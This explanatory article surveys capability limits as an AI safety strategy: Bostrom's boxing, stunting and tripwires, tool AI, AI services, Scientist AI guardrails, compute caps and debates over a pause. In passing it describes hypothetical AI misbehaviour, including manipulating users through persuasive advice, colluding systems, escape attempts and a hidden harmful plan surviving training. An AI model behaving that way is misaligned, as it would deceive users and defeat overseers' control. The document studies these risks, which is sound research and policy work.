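# Limiting AI capabilities as an option in alignment research, and what researchers have said about it

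## What limiting AI capabilities can mean

Limiting AI capabilities means preventing AI systems from being able to do certain things, or slowing the work that would make them more capable. Companies, governments and researchers discuss it mainly as a response to the risk of large-scale harm, either from people misusing very capable systems or from humans losing control of them. Alignment, a different response to the same risk, aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Many people who work on alignment also have views about limits, but these are hard to compare, partly because "limiting capabilities" can refer to several different policies.

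Capability is what an AI system can do, regardless of what it is disposed to do. Suppose a shop installs a chatbot to settle complaints and scores it by the number of complaints closed. If the chatbot becomes very good at talking customers into giving up, it is capable but misaligned, because its skill serves an end the shop never wanted. Making it less persuasive would reduce the damage without making it aligned. A phone's dictation feature that only writes down its owner's words, but gets every fifth one wrong, is aligned but weak. Capability and alignment are less separate than these examples suggest, because the phone's owner wants accuracy, so making the feature more skilled also brings it closer to what the owner intends.

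Alignment research is work that aims at alignment, such as developing new ways to train a model or to inspect its internal workings for signs of what it is pursuing. There is no official register of the people who do this work, so each survey of alignment researchers uses its own criteria for whom to include.

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "capability restraint" to mean "our ability to steer and restrain AI capability development" when safety requires it. This definition covers more than stopping development.

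### Five kinds of limit

People use the phrase "limiting capabilities" for at least five things:

- Designing a narrower or less autonomous system. Anthony Aguirre proposed in 2025, as Carlsmith relates in a later essay, that developers give up systems combining generality, autonomy and high capability and build "tool AI", which answers or assists without pursuing goals of its own over time.
- Removing one dangerous ability from a general system. A developer might strip papers on growing lethal viruses out of the training data, hoping for a model that can teach biology and cannot coach a would-be poisoner.
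- Putting a ceiling on compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. A law could forbid any training run above a fixed number of calculations.
- Slowing or pausing the frontier, meaning work on the most capable models of the day. Scher and colleagues proposed an international treaty in 2025 that would halt further progress, with the United States and China both joining.
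- Restricting who may use a finished model. A company might train a model that excels at breaking into computers and open it only to vetted security teams.

The first two change the model itself. A compute ceiling limits capability indirectly, and the limit weakens as engineers learn to get more from the same number of calculations. It appeals to governments because, as Carlsmith points out, frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives regulators a place to intervene. A pause leaves existing models unchanged and delays better ones, but the term is vague unless someone specifies which part of development stops (training runs, releases, or research in general). Restricted access leaves a fully capable model on the company's computers, where it could still be stolen.

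A person can consistently favour restricting hacking tools to vetted users and strongly oppose a pause, so anyone who reports that researchers "support limiting AI" has to say which limit they meant.

### Bostrom's two families of control

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew an older distinction between capability control and motivation selection. Both are ways to keep a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, from acting against its builders. Capability control means "restricting what the AI can do", in the words of the EA Forum's *Capability control method*, while motivation selection means shaping what the AI wants. John Danaher explains in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Bostrom treated this as a hard case of the principal-agent problem in economics, where an employer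 must get good work out of an employee who has other interests and better information. Engineers would have to apply either approach before the system became superintelligent, since they might be unable to impose anything on it afterwards.

Bostrom described four main methods of capability control. Boxing isolates the AI from the world, either physically or by restricting the flow of information, in the extreme case to a text terminal that returns only yes or no. Incentive methods design the AI's environment so that cooperating serves its own goals. Stunting limits the AI's abilities by giving it slow hardware, little memory or little data. Tripwires are tests and detectors that trigger a shutdown if the AI tries to escape, nears an ability threshold or shows suspicious internal changes. Laboratories' later promises to stop or add safeguards at stated capability levels are based on a similar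 idea.

Bostrom gave a numerical example of the incentive method, which is the least intuitive. Engineers build an AI that values only certain secret strings of digits, hand over these reward tokens one at a time, and set its preferences so that the next token always carries 99% of the remaining value. Suppose that cheating carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating a risk below 1%. The next token alone then makes cooperation worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the remaining value. If losing a token also ends the supply, cheating is worth at most 0.98, even if everything afterwards goes perfectly. A strict maximiser would therefore cooperate, though the margin is thin. Bostrom did not think this settled the matter, because humans administer the tokens, and an AI that came to distrust those humans, or to fear that they might be replaced, could take dangerous precautions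 to protect its supply.

Stunting comes closest to what people now mean by limiting capabilities, and Bostrom saw a dilemma in it. Engineers who stunt the AI too much end up with another piece of dumb software, and if they stunt it too little it overcomes its handicaps. Withholding data has a related weakness. An AI that receives only facts about peptide chemistry might still infer a great deal about other subjects, because nobody knows in advance what a sharp enough mind could deduce from a narrow set of facts. (Whether this applies to removing a single ability from a present-day model is an experimental question, and Bostrom was writing about superintelligence.)

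The motivation side also has four methods, listed in *Superintelligence 14*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book. Direct specification writes values or rules into the AI, as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics do. Domesticity gives the AI goals that reach only a small part of the world. With indirect normativity, engineers specify a procedure for finding out what people value, and the AI carries it out. Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already decent, such as an emulated human brain, and makes it smarter. Domesticity can resemble limiting capabilities, because an AI that seeks only to answer questions is limited in practice, though by its goals.

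Summaries of Bostrom's argument differ on how much he expected of capability control. In *The Central Argument Map*, a university seminar's diagram of the argument, motivation selection is the only control method with a chance of preventing a takeover. *Superintelligence 14* reports a milder conclusion to his chapter, that the question is which set of methods suits the situation. The two are compatible if capability control is a temporary help, which is roughly how the companion notes in *Superintelligence 13* describe it. They compare boxing, stunting and tripwires to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for something better but leaves a careful developer exposed to a less careful one. The notes add that this may be too gloomy, because a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an aligned one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

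Bostrom's division also appears in more recent work on how a developer might justify releasing a model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures around it are strong enough, it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or credible AI advisors vouch for it. Limiting capabilities would support the argument from inability, which no longer holds once a model becomes able to cause a catastrophe. The argument from trustworthiness would depend on alignment.

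### Why restraint and alignment can support each other

Bostrom's capability control applies to one machine, while Carlsmith's framework applies to a whole society of developers. Capability restraint is one of the framework's three "security factors". The other two are safety progress, which is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, and risk evaluation, which is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given line of development is.

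Carlsmith relates safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint in a deliberately simple model. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or released so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or release safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, restraint holds the frontier back, and risk evaluation estimates where both lie. He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry a slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight that shows where it is (risk evaluation), and they need the self-control to stand still until the lamp has melted it (restraint).

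Suppose a developer's safety range is at 5 and rises by 1 a year, while its frontier is at 4 and rises by 2 a year. After one year both are at 6, and from then on every new model is beyond what the developer can make safe. If the developer holds its frontier still for the second year while alignment work continues, the range reaches 7 and the frontier stays at 6, which allows one more year of safe progress at the old speed. If nobody does any alignment work during the pause, both are still at 6 when it ends and the developer has gained nothing. The value of a pause therefore depends on the work done during it, and without the pause that work may come too late.

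Restraint and alignment are complements in this sense, but they are also partly substitutes, since a developer whose safety range rose by 2 a year would have no need to pause in this example. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) addresses the safety side of the gap. It came out of a meeting that Singapore convened to drive investment in safety research so that the research keeps pace with capabilities. Carlsmith acknowledges that real capability has many dimensions and that safety comes in degrees, and one cautious developer does little about an incautious rival, but the basic dependence between restraint and alignment remains.

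Much alignment research needs capable models to study, so a halt that forbids all work on them would block the research it was meant to make time for. Some advocates of restraint want the time for something other than alignment research. As Carlsmith understands them, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about alignment, would start with a global pause, then enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter humans.

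Carlsmith's scheme also classifies some work differently from Bostrom's. In Bostrom's terms, building better containment for AI systems is capability control. Carlsmith counts it as safety progress, because restricting an AI's options for misbehaviour makes a given level of capability safer to have. An engineer who works on containment could therefore honestly say either that she favours limiting AI capabilities or that she doesn't, depending on which scheme she uses.

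### Four attitudes towards restraint

A researcher who "supports" restraint may think it desirable, think governments or companies could achieve and sustain it, or spend time working for it or endorse it publicly. Or she may want only the option to stop later if the evidence gets worse, without wanting to stop today. Carlsmith calls creating this option "building the brakes." Reports on what researchers think often don't distinguish between these positions.

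Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for years. He is much less sure about the restraint that real governments could manage, but he thinks people should try hard to become able to restrain development if safety requires it.

Marta, an invented researcher, studies the internal workings of models at an AI company. She thinks a two-year international halt to training models larger than today's would be desirable if every country kept to it, but she doesn't think it is feasible, because she expects at least one government to cheat. She works full-time on alignment and does no work towards a halt. This year she wants governments to create the option of a halt, which to her means a register of large chip clusters and inspectors with the right to enter them. She would vote against starting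 a halt before those exist. Her colleague thinks a halt is feasible, since so few firms can make the chips, but that it would be a mistake.

Marta might well sign an open letter supporting a halt that everyone observes, but she would say no if a pollster asked whether governments should halt training now. In a forecasting survey she would be among the sceptics. Anyone who looked up her employer would conclude that she was helping to advance AI capabilities.

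## The argument over building deliberately limited systems

A developer can limit an AI system by designing it to do less, even if other developers don't limit theirs. Since 2012 researchers have proposed several such designs. Some limit the system's abilities, as Bostrom's stunting would. Others leave the system as capable as possible but remove its autonomy, so that it answers, predicts or advises and a person decides what to do. Critics have raised much the same objection to all of these designs: people who use a limited system will lose out to people who don't, so few will use one for long.

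### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was repeatedly asked to assess the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The Institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendliness" that would let someone build a superintelligent AI with goals humans could live with. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if the builders had an apparently airtight argument that the AI was safe and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. His reason was that the builders would be relying entirely on a complicated, untested theory. He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

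Karnofsky gave Google Maps as an example of a tool, which he contrasted with an agent. Google Maps considers many routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, which the driver can follow or ignore. Both tools and agents start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays a summary of the calculation, including the action's probable results and which alternatives scored well.

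Programmers would limit the system's autonomy by leaving out the instructions for executing the action it chooses. Karnofsky expected a very capable general tool to remain extraordinarily useful. It could help people design a safe agent, since they could inspect its reasoning and test proposed goals before giving them to anything that acts. He also distinguished it from a boxed AI, because a tool would have no aims of its own to contain. If it needed more data, it could display a recommendation for collecting them, and if programmers used it to build its successor, they could set the process to stop after a fixed number of rounds.

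Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Institute, replied that the proposal sounds safe mainly because Karnofsky described it in English. He argued that Google Maps can score routes because route-finding is a well-defined, well-understood problem. A planner for open-ended problems could never check every possible action, so it would have to search by rules of thumb, and the plan it displayed would depend on those rules as well as on the goal. It might also have to invent new methods. Computer scientists needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to be able to solve any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves, and a tool that outperformed them on such problems would have to be able to do original research.

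Someone must then understand the tool's output. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, a biologist who asks why may get an answer that no human could check. The programmers might have the tool pick whichever explanation works best on the user, but then it is choosing words for their effect on a person. For example, if a tool scores its messages by how happy they leave the user, the highest-scoring message may be one that persuades the user to take drugs.

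Yudkowsky granted that a planner that never modified itself would spare its builders some problems, but he claimed that solving the rest would take the same specialists who would work on a safe agent. This is a good answer to Karnofsky's suggestion that tools might make Friendliness research unnecessary. It doesn't settle whether a tool would be safer than an equally capable agent, and Karnofsky's case looks stronger there, because a person who can decline a bad plan is at least one more safeguard.

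### Artificial stupidity

Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy wanted to limit ability as well. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, start from video games, where programmers often make a computer-controlled enemy miss its first shot so that the player notices the attack. They propose similar handicaps to keep an AGI at or below human level:

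- Storage of no more than about 10 gigabytes, since a larger store could hold a copy of Wikipedia. They suggest that 10 million bits might be enough, a figure they take from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machines that pass for human in conversation.
- A short-term memory with room for two or three items, and slow retrieval from long-term memory.
- Artificial delays, such as 100 milliseconds to process a complex image (about what a brain needs) and more time for decisions with more options.
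- A ban on self-improvement, which programmers would write in as a rule or support by encrypting the system's source code.
- Human biases. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take, should make the AGI bad at planning a takeover. The spotlight effect, the feeling that others are watching more closely than they are, should make it behave when nobody is looking.

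A deliberately limited system should still provide the benefits of general intelligence, at a level people can manage. In an online discussion of *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, a co-author said that developers could also use several such sub-human systems to help design a safer AGI.

The hardware limits are a poor measure of ability. A language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which is well under the ceiling, and models of that size can write code and discuss medicine. Trazzi and Yampolskiy raise a similar problem. They cite an estimate that the brain performs at most 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, but note that evolution may have built the brain inefficiently, so a machine limited to the same number could still be more intelligent.

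Conservatism, one of the proposed biases, is meant to keep the AGI's original values in place. That helps only if those values were good to begin with, so this part of the scheme assumes the alignment work has already been done. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also argue that a human-level AGI would lack the superhuman persuasive powers it would need to get people to change its code. This argument is weak, because ordinary humans often persuade each other to break rules.

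They acknowledge that a machine under such heavy constraints may never reach general intelligence, that the ban on self-modification may conflict with letting people correct the system, and that no safe superintelligence could come out of this design. This is Bostrom's dilemma about stunting, applied to specific numerical limits. In *Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) repeated the hardware limits and asked data scientists to start collecting measurements of human abilities, because many tasks had no standardized measurements.

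### AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed limiting an AI system's task but not its knowledge or skill. His example is a translation system, which takes in a text, outputs a translation and is then finished. It might know more physics, history and psychology than any human, because that knowledge helps with difficult passages, but the task doesn't reward planning for next year. If developers train it for both quality and efficiency, training tends to remove any computation that doesn't help it translate.

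Drexler also separates using a system from developing it. The translator never rewrites itself. Instead, other systems that specialise in AI development produce a new version for people to test and release. He calls the collection "comprehensive AI services". Since the services would include creating new services, the collection could eventually do whatever a general AI could, even though each part would have a bounded job.

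In a standard warning about AGI, an agent told to cure cancer steals resources or kidnaps test subjects to do it. Drexler answers that nobody would organise medical research as one task. Different systems would model cells, run experiments and assess competing proposals, and existing ethics rules and regulators would still apply. He would also have systems criticise one another's proposals without memory of earlier rounds, in which they might have learned to collude.

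Drexler also addresses Yudkowsky's worry about persuasive tools. He proposes scoring advice by what would happen if the client took it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treatment A cures 80% of the patients who accept it, but only half accept, while treatment B cures 60% and nearly everyone accepts. An adviser scored on total cures does better by recommending B, and can also gain by making A sound more pleasant than it is. If the adviser is scored on the cure rate among those who accept, A scores higher, and the wording of the advice doesn't affect the score. Drexler concedes that competition might still favour advisers that tell clients what they like to hear.

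Drexler's boldest claim was that the incentive to build self-modifying agents is "remarkably small", because anyone who could build one could more easily build AI services instead. This was a forecast as well as a recommendation. In a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) calls the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He revisited the forecast four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but a single large language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, which made general agents easier to develop than he had thought. He still saw no good argument for building powerful unitary agents, but wrote that their development "seems likely".

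### Scientist AI and Keep the Future Human

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. The other answers questions using all the plausible theories together. The design limits the system's agency, but it should remain useful for scientific research and as a guardrail around AI agents.

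In a hypothetical case, an agent in a hospital tries to run a command on the records system, and the Scientist AI, acting as a guardrail, estimates the risk that the command will destroy patient files. A theory with 90% probability implies a 1% risk, and another with 10% probability implies a 40% risk. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, so a guardrail with a 2% threshold blocks the command. If it used only the more probable theory, it would estimate the risk at 1% and allow the command.

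The hospital still has an agent, and the guardrail is only as reliable as its estimates. A determined user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and feeding each answer to a separate program that carries it out. The same method works on Karnofsky's tool.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in "Keep the Future Human" that people could give up AI systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability and still have systems with only one or two of these properties. Examples are a self-driving car, which acts autonomously but only drives, and a broadly knowledgeable adviser that never acts. He proposes legal caps on compute of about 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model and about 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running one, and the heaviest legal liability for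 systems that have all three properties.

A compute cap limits capabilities in general, both good and bad, but it doesn't stop a company from giving a smaller model a bank account and letting it act freely. Liability targets the dangerous combination, but it depends on courts being able to tell when a system is too autonomous. As Carlsmith describes the proposal, Aguirre hopes that tool AI can still deliver much of what people want from advanced AI.

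### The competitiveness objection

The main objection to all these designs goes like this:

1. A limited system does some valuable work worse, more slowly or at greater expense than an unlimited system of the same generation.
2. Buyers notice quality and price. They notice the risk much less, partly because much of it falls on other people.
3. Developers who sell limited systems therefore lose customers, and with them the money to build the next model.
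4. The most capable systems in use end up coming from developers who skipped the limits, and those were the systems that most needed them.

If this is right, a safe design has to be competitive, or something has to make up the difference.

The best-known argument for the first step comes from the writer Gwern Branwen, who wrote in 2016 that tools come under steady pressure to become agents. If a person must approve every action, the system can work only as fast as that person reads, and once its advice is nearly always right, checking it no longer seems worth the effort. Branwen also argued that a system that can choose what to compute, which examples to study or which experiment to run next will learn better than one that takes what it is given, so an agent may do even the tool's own job better.

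The first kind of pressure is common in ordinary software. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described writing programs that answer a question and then, once the answers prove reliable, letting them act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had learned how to do this safely through many errors, and still got surprises. Yudkowsky made a similar point against Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of a tool. He noted that cars apply stability control without the driver's permission, and that trading programs buy and sell too quickly for anyone to approve each order.

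### When a developer would pay

Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI, has a useful way of putting the problem. The alignment tax is whatever performance, money or time a developer gives up by making a system aligned. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to build the misaligned version, and if nobody knew how to build an aligned system at all, the tax would be infinite. Between these extremes people can try to lower the tax, as most technical alignment research does, or try to get developers to pay it. The cost of a deliberate limit works in the same way, provided that the limit really does buy safety. (Experimenters have measured the tax for particular training methods, but a company also has to count lost sales.)

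This example is hypothetical, and its figures are invented. A company can sell an office agent that signs contracts and pays bills by itself, or a tool that drafts everything and waits for approval. The agent would earn $100 million a year in profit and the tool $75 million, so the tax on choosing the tool is $25 million a year. Each year the agent has a 4% chance of causing a disaster that does $1 billion of damage, and the tool has a 1% chance. The tool therefore lowers the company's expected yearly losses by 3% of whatever share of the damage the company would have to pay. If a rival starts selling agents, the company's agent would earn $90 million and its tool only $40 million, which doubles the tax to $50 million.

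| Situation | Tax per year | Expected losses avoided | The company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival; company pays $300 million of the damage | $25 million | $9 million | the agent |
| No rival; company pays all of the damage | $25 million | $30 million | the tool |
| A rival sells agents; company pays all of the damage | $50 million | $30 million | the agent |
| The same, plus a $60 million annual fine for selling agents, with a 50% chance of detection | $50 million | $60 million | the tool |

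At these odds, any fine above $40 million is enough to close the gap between the tax and the losses avoided. If the rival faces the same fine, it may switch too, and some of the lost customers may come back.

A company can't pay out more than it has, which limits how well liability can deter it. Fines for merely selling the agent avoid this problem. If the company in this example is worth $500 million, a $1 billion disaster costs it only $500 million before it goes bankrupt. Selling the tool instead of the agent then saves it just $15 million a year in expected losses, so it sells the agent even without a rival. For a catastrophe on the scale that worries alignment researchers, the threat of a lawsuit is close to useless, so rules would have to apply before the harm.

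### The replies

Drexler disputes the first step of the objection because he thinks people exaggerate how much human oversight slows things down. Basic research on better algorithms could run fast with little supervision, while the people who guide a particular product's development help make it something customers want. In a military or business emergency, automated systems could respond at machine speed and leave the strategy to humans, who could choose quickly from a few excellent options. He also expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because the benefit of giving it up would shrink as the systems' advice improved.

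Drexler is probably right about advice, since a minister who consults an AI on tax policy loses little by making the final decision herself. He is less convincing on long jobs that consist of thousands of small actions, such as rebuilding a company's software overnight. If the system has to stop 400 times for approval, the job won't be finished by morning, and the approver may well stop reading the requests.

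Karnofsky answered an early version of the objection, which held that programmers racing for power would choose to build agents. He replied that people reckless enough to do so would hardly slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the sensible precaution is security that stops anyone from launching an unsafe agent. This is a fair criticism of the Singularity Institute's strategy, but it also makes safety depend on preventing agents rather than on designing tools. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* doubted that anyone could keep preventing them, and guessed that by 2080 a student with $200 could buy enough computing power to build an AGI agent.

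Regulation addresses the later steps of the objection, because no company loses customers by obeying a law that forbids the unlimited system to everyone. Carlsmith is more hopeful about this within one country than between countries, though still fairly pessimistic. He argues that one of the basic functions of a state is to help private actors coordinate where they otherwise wouldn't. He would expect companies taking on a meaningful risk of human extinction to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and would make it illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party had certified that the system met clear standards. A foreign rival not bound by the law would keep its advantage, which is why proposals like Aguirre's also call for treaties that cap compute.

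Even if every country joined, society would go without whatever only the unlimited systems could provide. Carlsmith thinks there may be a large range of narrow, less autonomous or short-sighted systems that deliver many of the same benefits, but he guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than advocates of strategies like Aguirre's tend to hope. He doesn't estimate how much would be lost. Branwen's argument gives some reason to agree with him. If acting and experimenting make a system more intelligent, a ban on autonomy would also sacrifice some of the scientific progress that tool AI was supposed to preserve.

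### What developers have built by late 2026

Early chatbots resembled Karnofsky's tool in that they produced text and left users to act on it, but they lacked the transparency he was counting on. Unlike a route planner, a language model doesn't keep a list of scored options that a user can look through, and programmers can't find where planning ends and presentation begins. Companies have since connected the same kind of model to web browsers, email and programs that run code, and now sell the result as agents. This is what Branwen expected, but it is weaker evidence that tools can't stay tools, since hardly anyone who could have prevented the change was trying to.

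The AI services Drexler described already partly exist. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* he pointed to developers who adapt general models to particular tasks through extra training and careful instructions, which makes the models cheaper and more reliable. But this specialisation is easy to undo. He warned that someone can prompt a model trained on human writing to play an agent that plans world conquest, even if there is no economic reason for such an agent to exist.

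Trazzi and Yampolskiy reported no experiments with their handicaps. Developers who want to weaken a model today tend to target particular knowledge, for instance by filtering the training data. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. His group's proposal was a research plan, and only a working system would show whether a pure predictor can match an agent at science. Aguirre's caps need legislation, and no government has enacted them.

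## The argument over slowing the frontier

For years, people who worried about AI considered a deliberate slowdown unrealistic, even one imposed by law on every developer at once. Since 2022 some have changed their minds, and the debate has shifted to whether a slowdown would do more good than harm.

### Why people dismissed the idea

In an August 2022 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental campaigners all went to the same parties (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He wrote that two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest companies advancing capabilities. Many safety researchers thought the best hope was to delay superintelligence until someone knew how to align it, but they stayed friendly with the people building it.

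Alexander also gave reasons not to campaign against AI progress. He thought a campaign would mostly slow the most careful American companies, so less careful developers would reach advanced AI first. A worldwide agreement looked very hard to reach. The campaign would also antagonise people inside the laboratories whose goodwill the safety researchers needed.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. He thought restraint by the leading developers could only delay the disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

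In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts accused her colleagues of a double standard. She had watched people spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence while thinking it absurdly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She guessed that some efforts to slow AI were probably worthwhile, and mainly wanted people to think about them before saying no.

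Her evidence was a list of valuable technologies that societies have held back. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Cloning people or editing their genes might make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues either, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Economic incentives can also be too weak to get a technology developed promptly, even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

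These cases show that delay is common, which refutes the claim that technology can't be slowed. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI, because few of the technologies offered governments a military advantage. Nuclear weapons did, and the great powers built them before negotiating limits.

Grace also thought people pictured slowing AI as either terrorism or a utopian world treaty, when many smaller measures would count. Researchers can turn down jobs, funders can move money to safer projects, and laboratories can agree in advance on when they would stop. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged for journals to delay publishing nuclear research that might have helped Germany. She replied to Yudkowsky that an extra year is worth having, because safety work continues, relations between countries change, and public opinion can turn quickly, as it did in February 2020 when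 Covid spread.

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* took up Alexander's comparison and called for an AI equivalent of environmentalists who promote alternative energy. These people would work directly on longer lives or abundant energy and reject the idea that someone must build AGI first.

### The 2023 case against a pause

An open letter calling for a pause brought the idea to a wide audience in March 2023. That September, AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in an EA Forum debate that a pause would probably backfire.

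Her first concern was the quality of alignment research, which she thought depends on trial and error. Researchers observe an AI misbehaving, try a correction and see whether it works. During a pause they could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well. She compared this to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to study. They produced mostly theory, and in her view little of it helped with modern systems.

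The comparison is rather loose, because researchers in 2015 had no general language model, whereas a pause in 2023 would have left them with one they understood poorly and could study for years. But Belrose was right that some problems may appear only in stronger models, and researchers could not observe those during a pause. A government could exempt alignment research from the pause, though someone would then have to decide which projects qualified.

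Belrose was also less worried about alignment than most advocates of a pause. Engineers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She therefore expected training to remove a secret plan to harm people, since the plan would add complexity without helping the model score well. This is a reason for optimism, but engineers can read the numbers without knowing what they do. Training might also fail to remove a plan that never affected the model's behaviour during training.

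Belrose also objected that a pause creates an overhang, meaning unused potential that allows a sudden jump when the restraint ends. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years. If governments stopped large training runs but let chip companies carry on at that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all of it at once when the pause ended. Belrose thought nearly all the risk of a misalignment catastrophe came from sudden jumps like this, because they leave no time to notice and fix mistakes.

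The size of the overhang depends on the length of the pause. At the same rate, six months of chip progress adds only about 15%, and two years about 74%. A government could lift the limit in stages, or limit chip production as well. Belrose doubted that real politicians would manage a careful schedule, and she expected the end of the pause to become a political fight that had little to do with the state of safety research.

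Belrose also expected any realistic pause to leave some countries out. She thought the least cautious researchers would move to those countries or work remotely for companies there, and illegal laboratories would rent foreign chips. Supporters of an international treaty can accept most of this, since it is an argument against a pause that only some countries join. Belrose objected to a global pause too, because a government strong enough to enforce it everywhere might become a permanent tyranny.

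### MIRI's call for a global halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted more than a pause. It had worked on the theory of alignment for longer than almost any other group, but by 2024 its leaders had given up on that work for the time being. According to a strategy update from that year, which Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares thought humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first.

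MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how countries might bring about a halt. They would first build an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They might then use it to impose a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems, lasting until the field had good reason to be confident that progress could resume without catastrophic risk.

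In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that the treaty they propose would have no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. The breadth of the ban fits Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that partial restraint would only postpone the disaster, so he seems to have changed his mind more about what is worth attempting than about what would work.

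Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Second World War as an example of what humanity can do, noting that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The example is a good answer to the objection that a halt would cost too much, but a weaker answer to the political problem, because the Allied governments agreed that they had an enemy and today's governments don't agree that superintelligence would be one.

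Aaron Scher and his colleagues at MIRI turned the demand into a draft treaty in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's cap and below outside estimates of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips.

### Whether rivals have to race

People who doubt that the United States and China would both join such a treaty often describe the two countries' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Grace showed that a race to build dangerous AI may not work this way, although an ordinary arms race does.

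In her example two players each own 10 units, and building costs 1. If only one player builds, that player takes everything the other has. So far it always pays to build. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10 units in a catastrophe. A player can then expect these results:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

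If you build alone, you pay 1 for an even chance of gaining or losing 10, which averages −1. If both build, neither side takes anything, and each pays 1 and has a 50% chance of losing 10. The best choice is therefore to copy the rival. With her other numbers unchanged, the game stays an ordinary arms race as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 45%. Above 90%, nobody should build even if the rival does.

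Game theorists call the middle case a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each hunter is happy to go after the stag if the others will too, so they can cooperate without acting against their own interests, as long as they trust each other.

In a March 2026 essay, Carlsmith gave a version with two countries. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too, since winning would lower the risk and lead to a world you prefer. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

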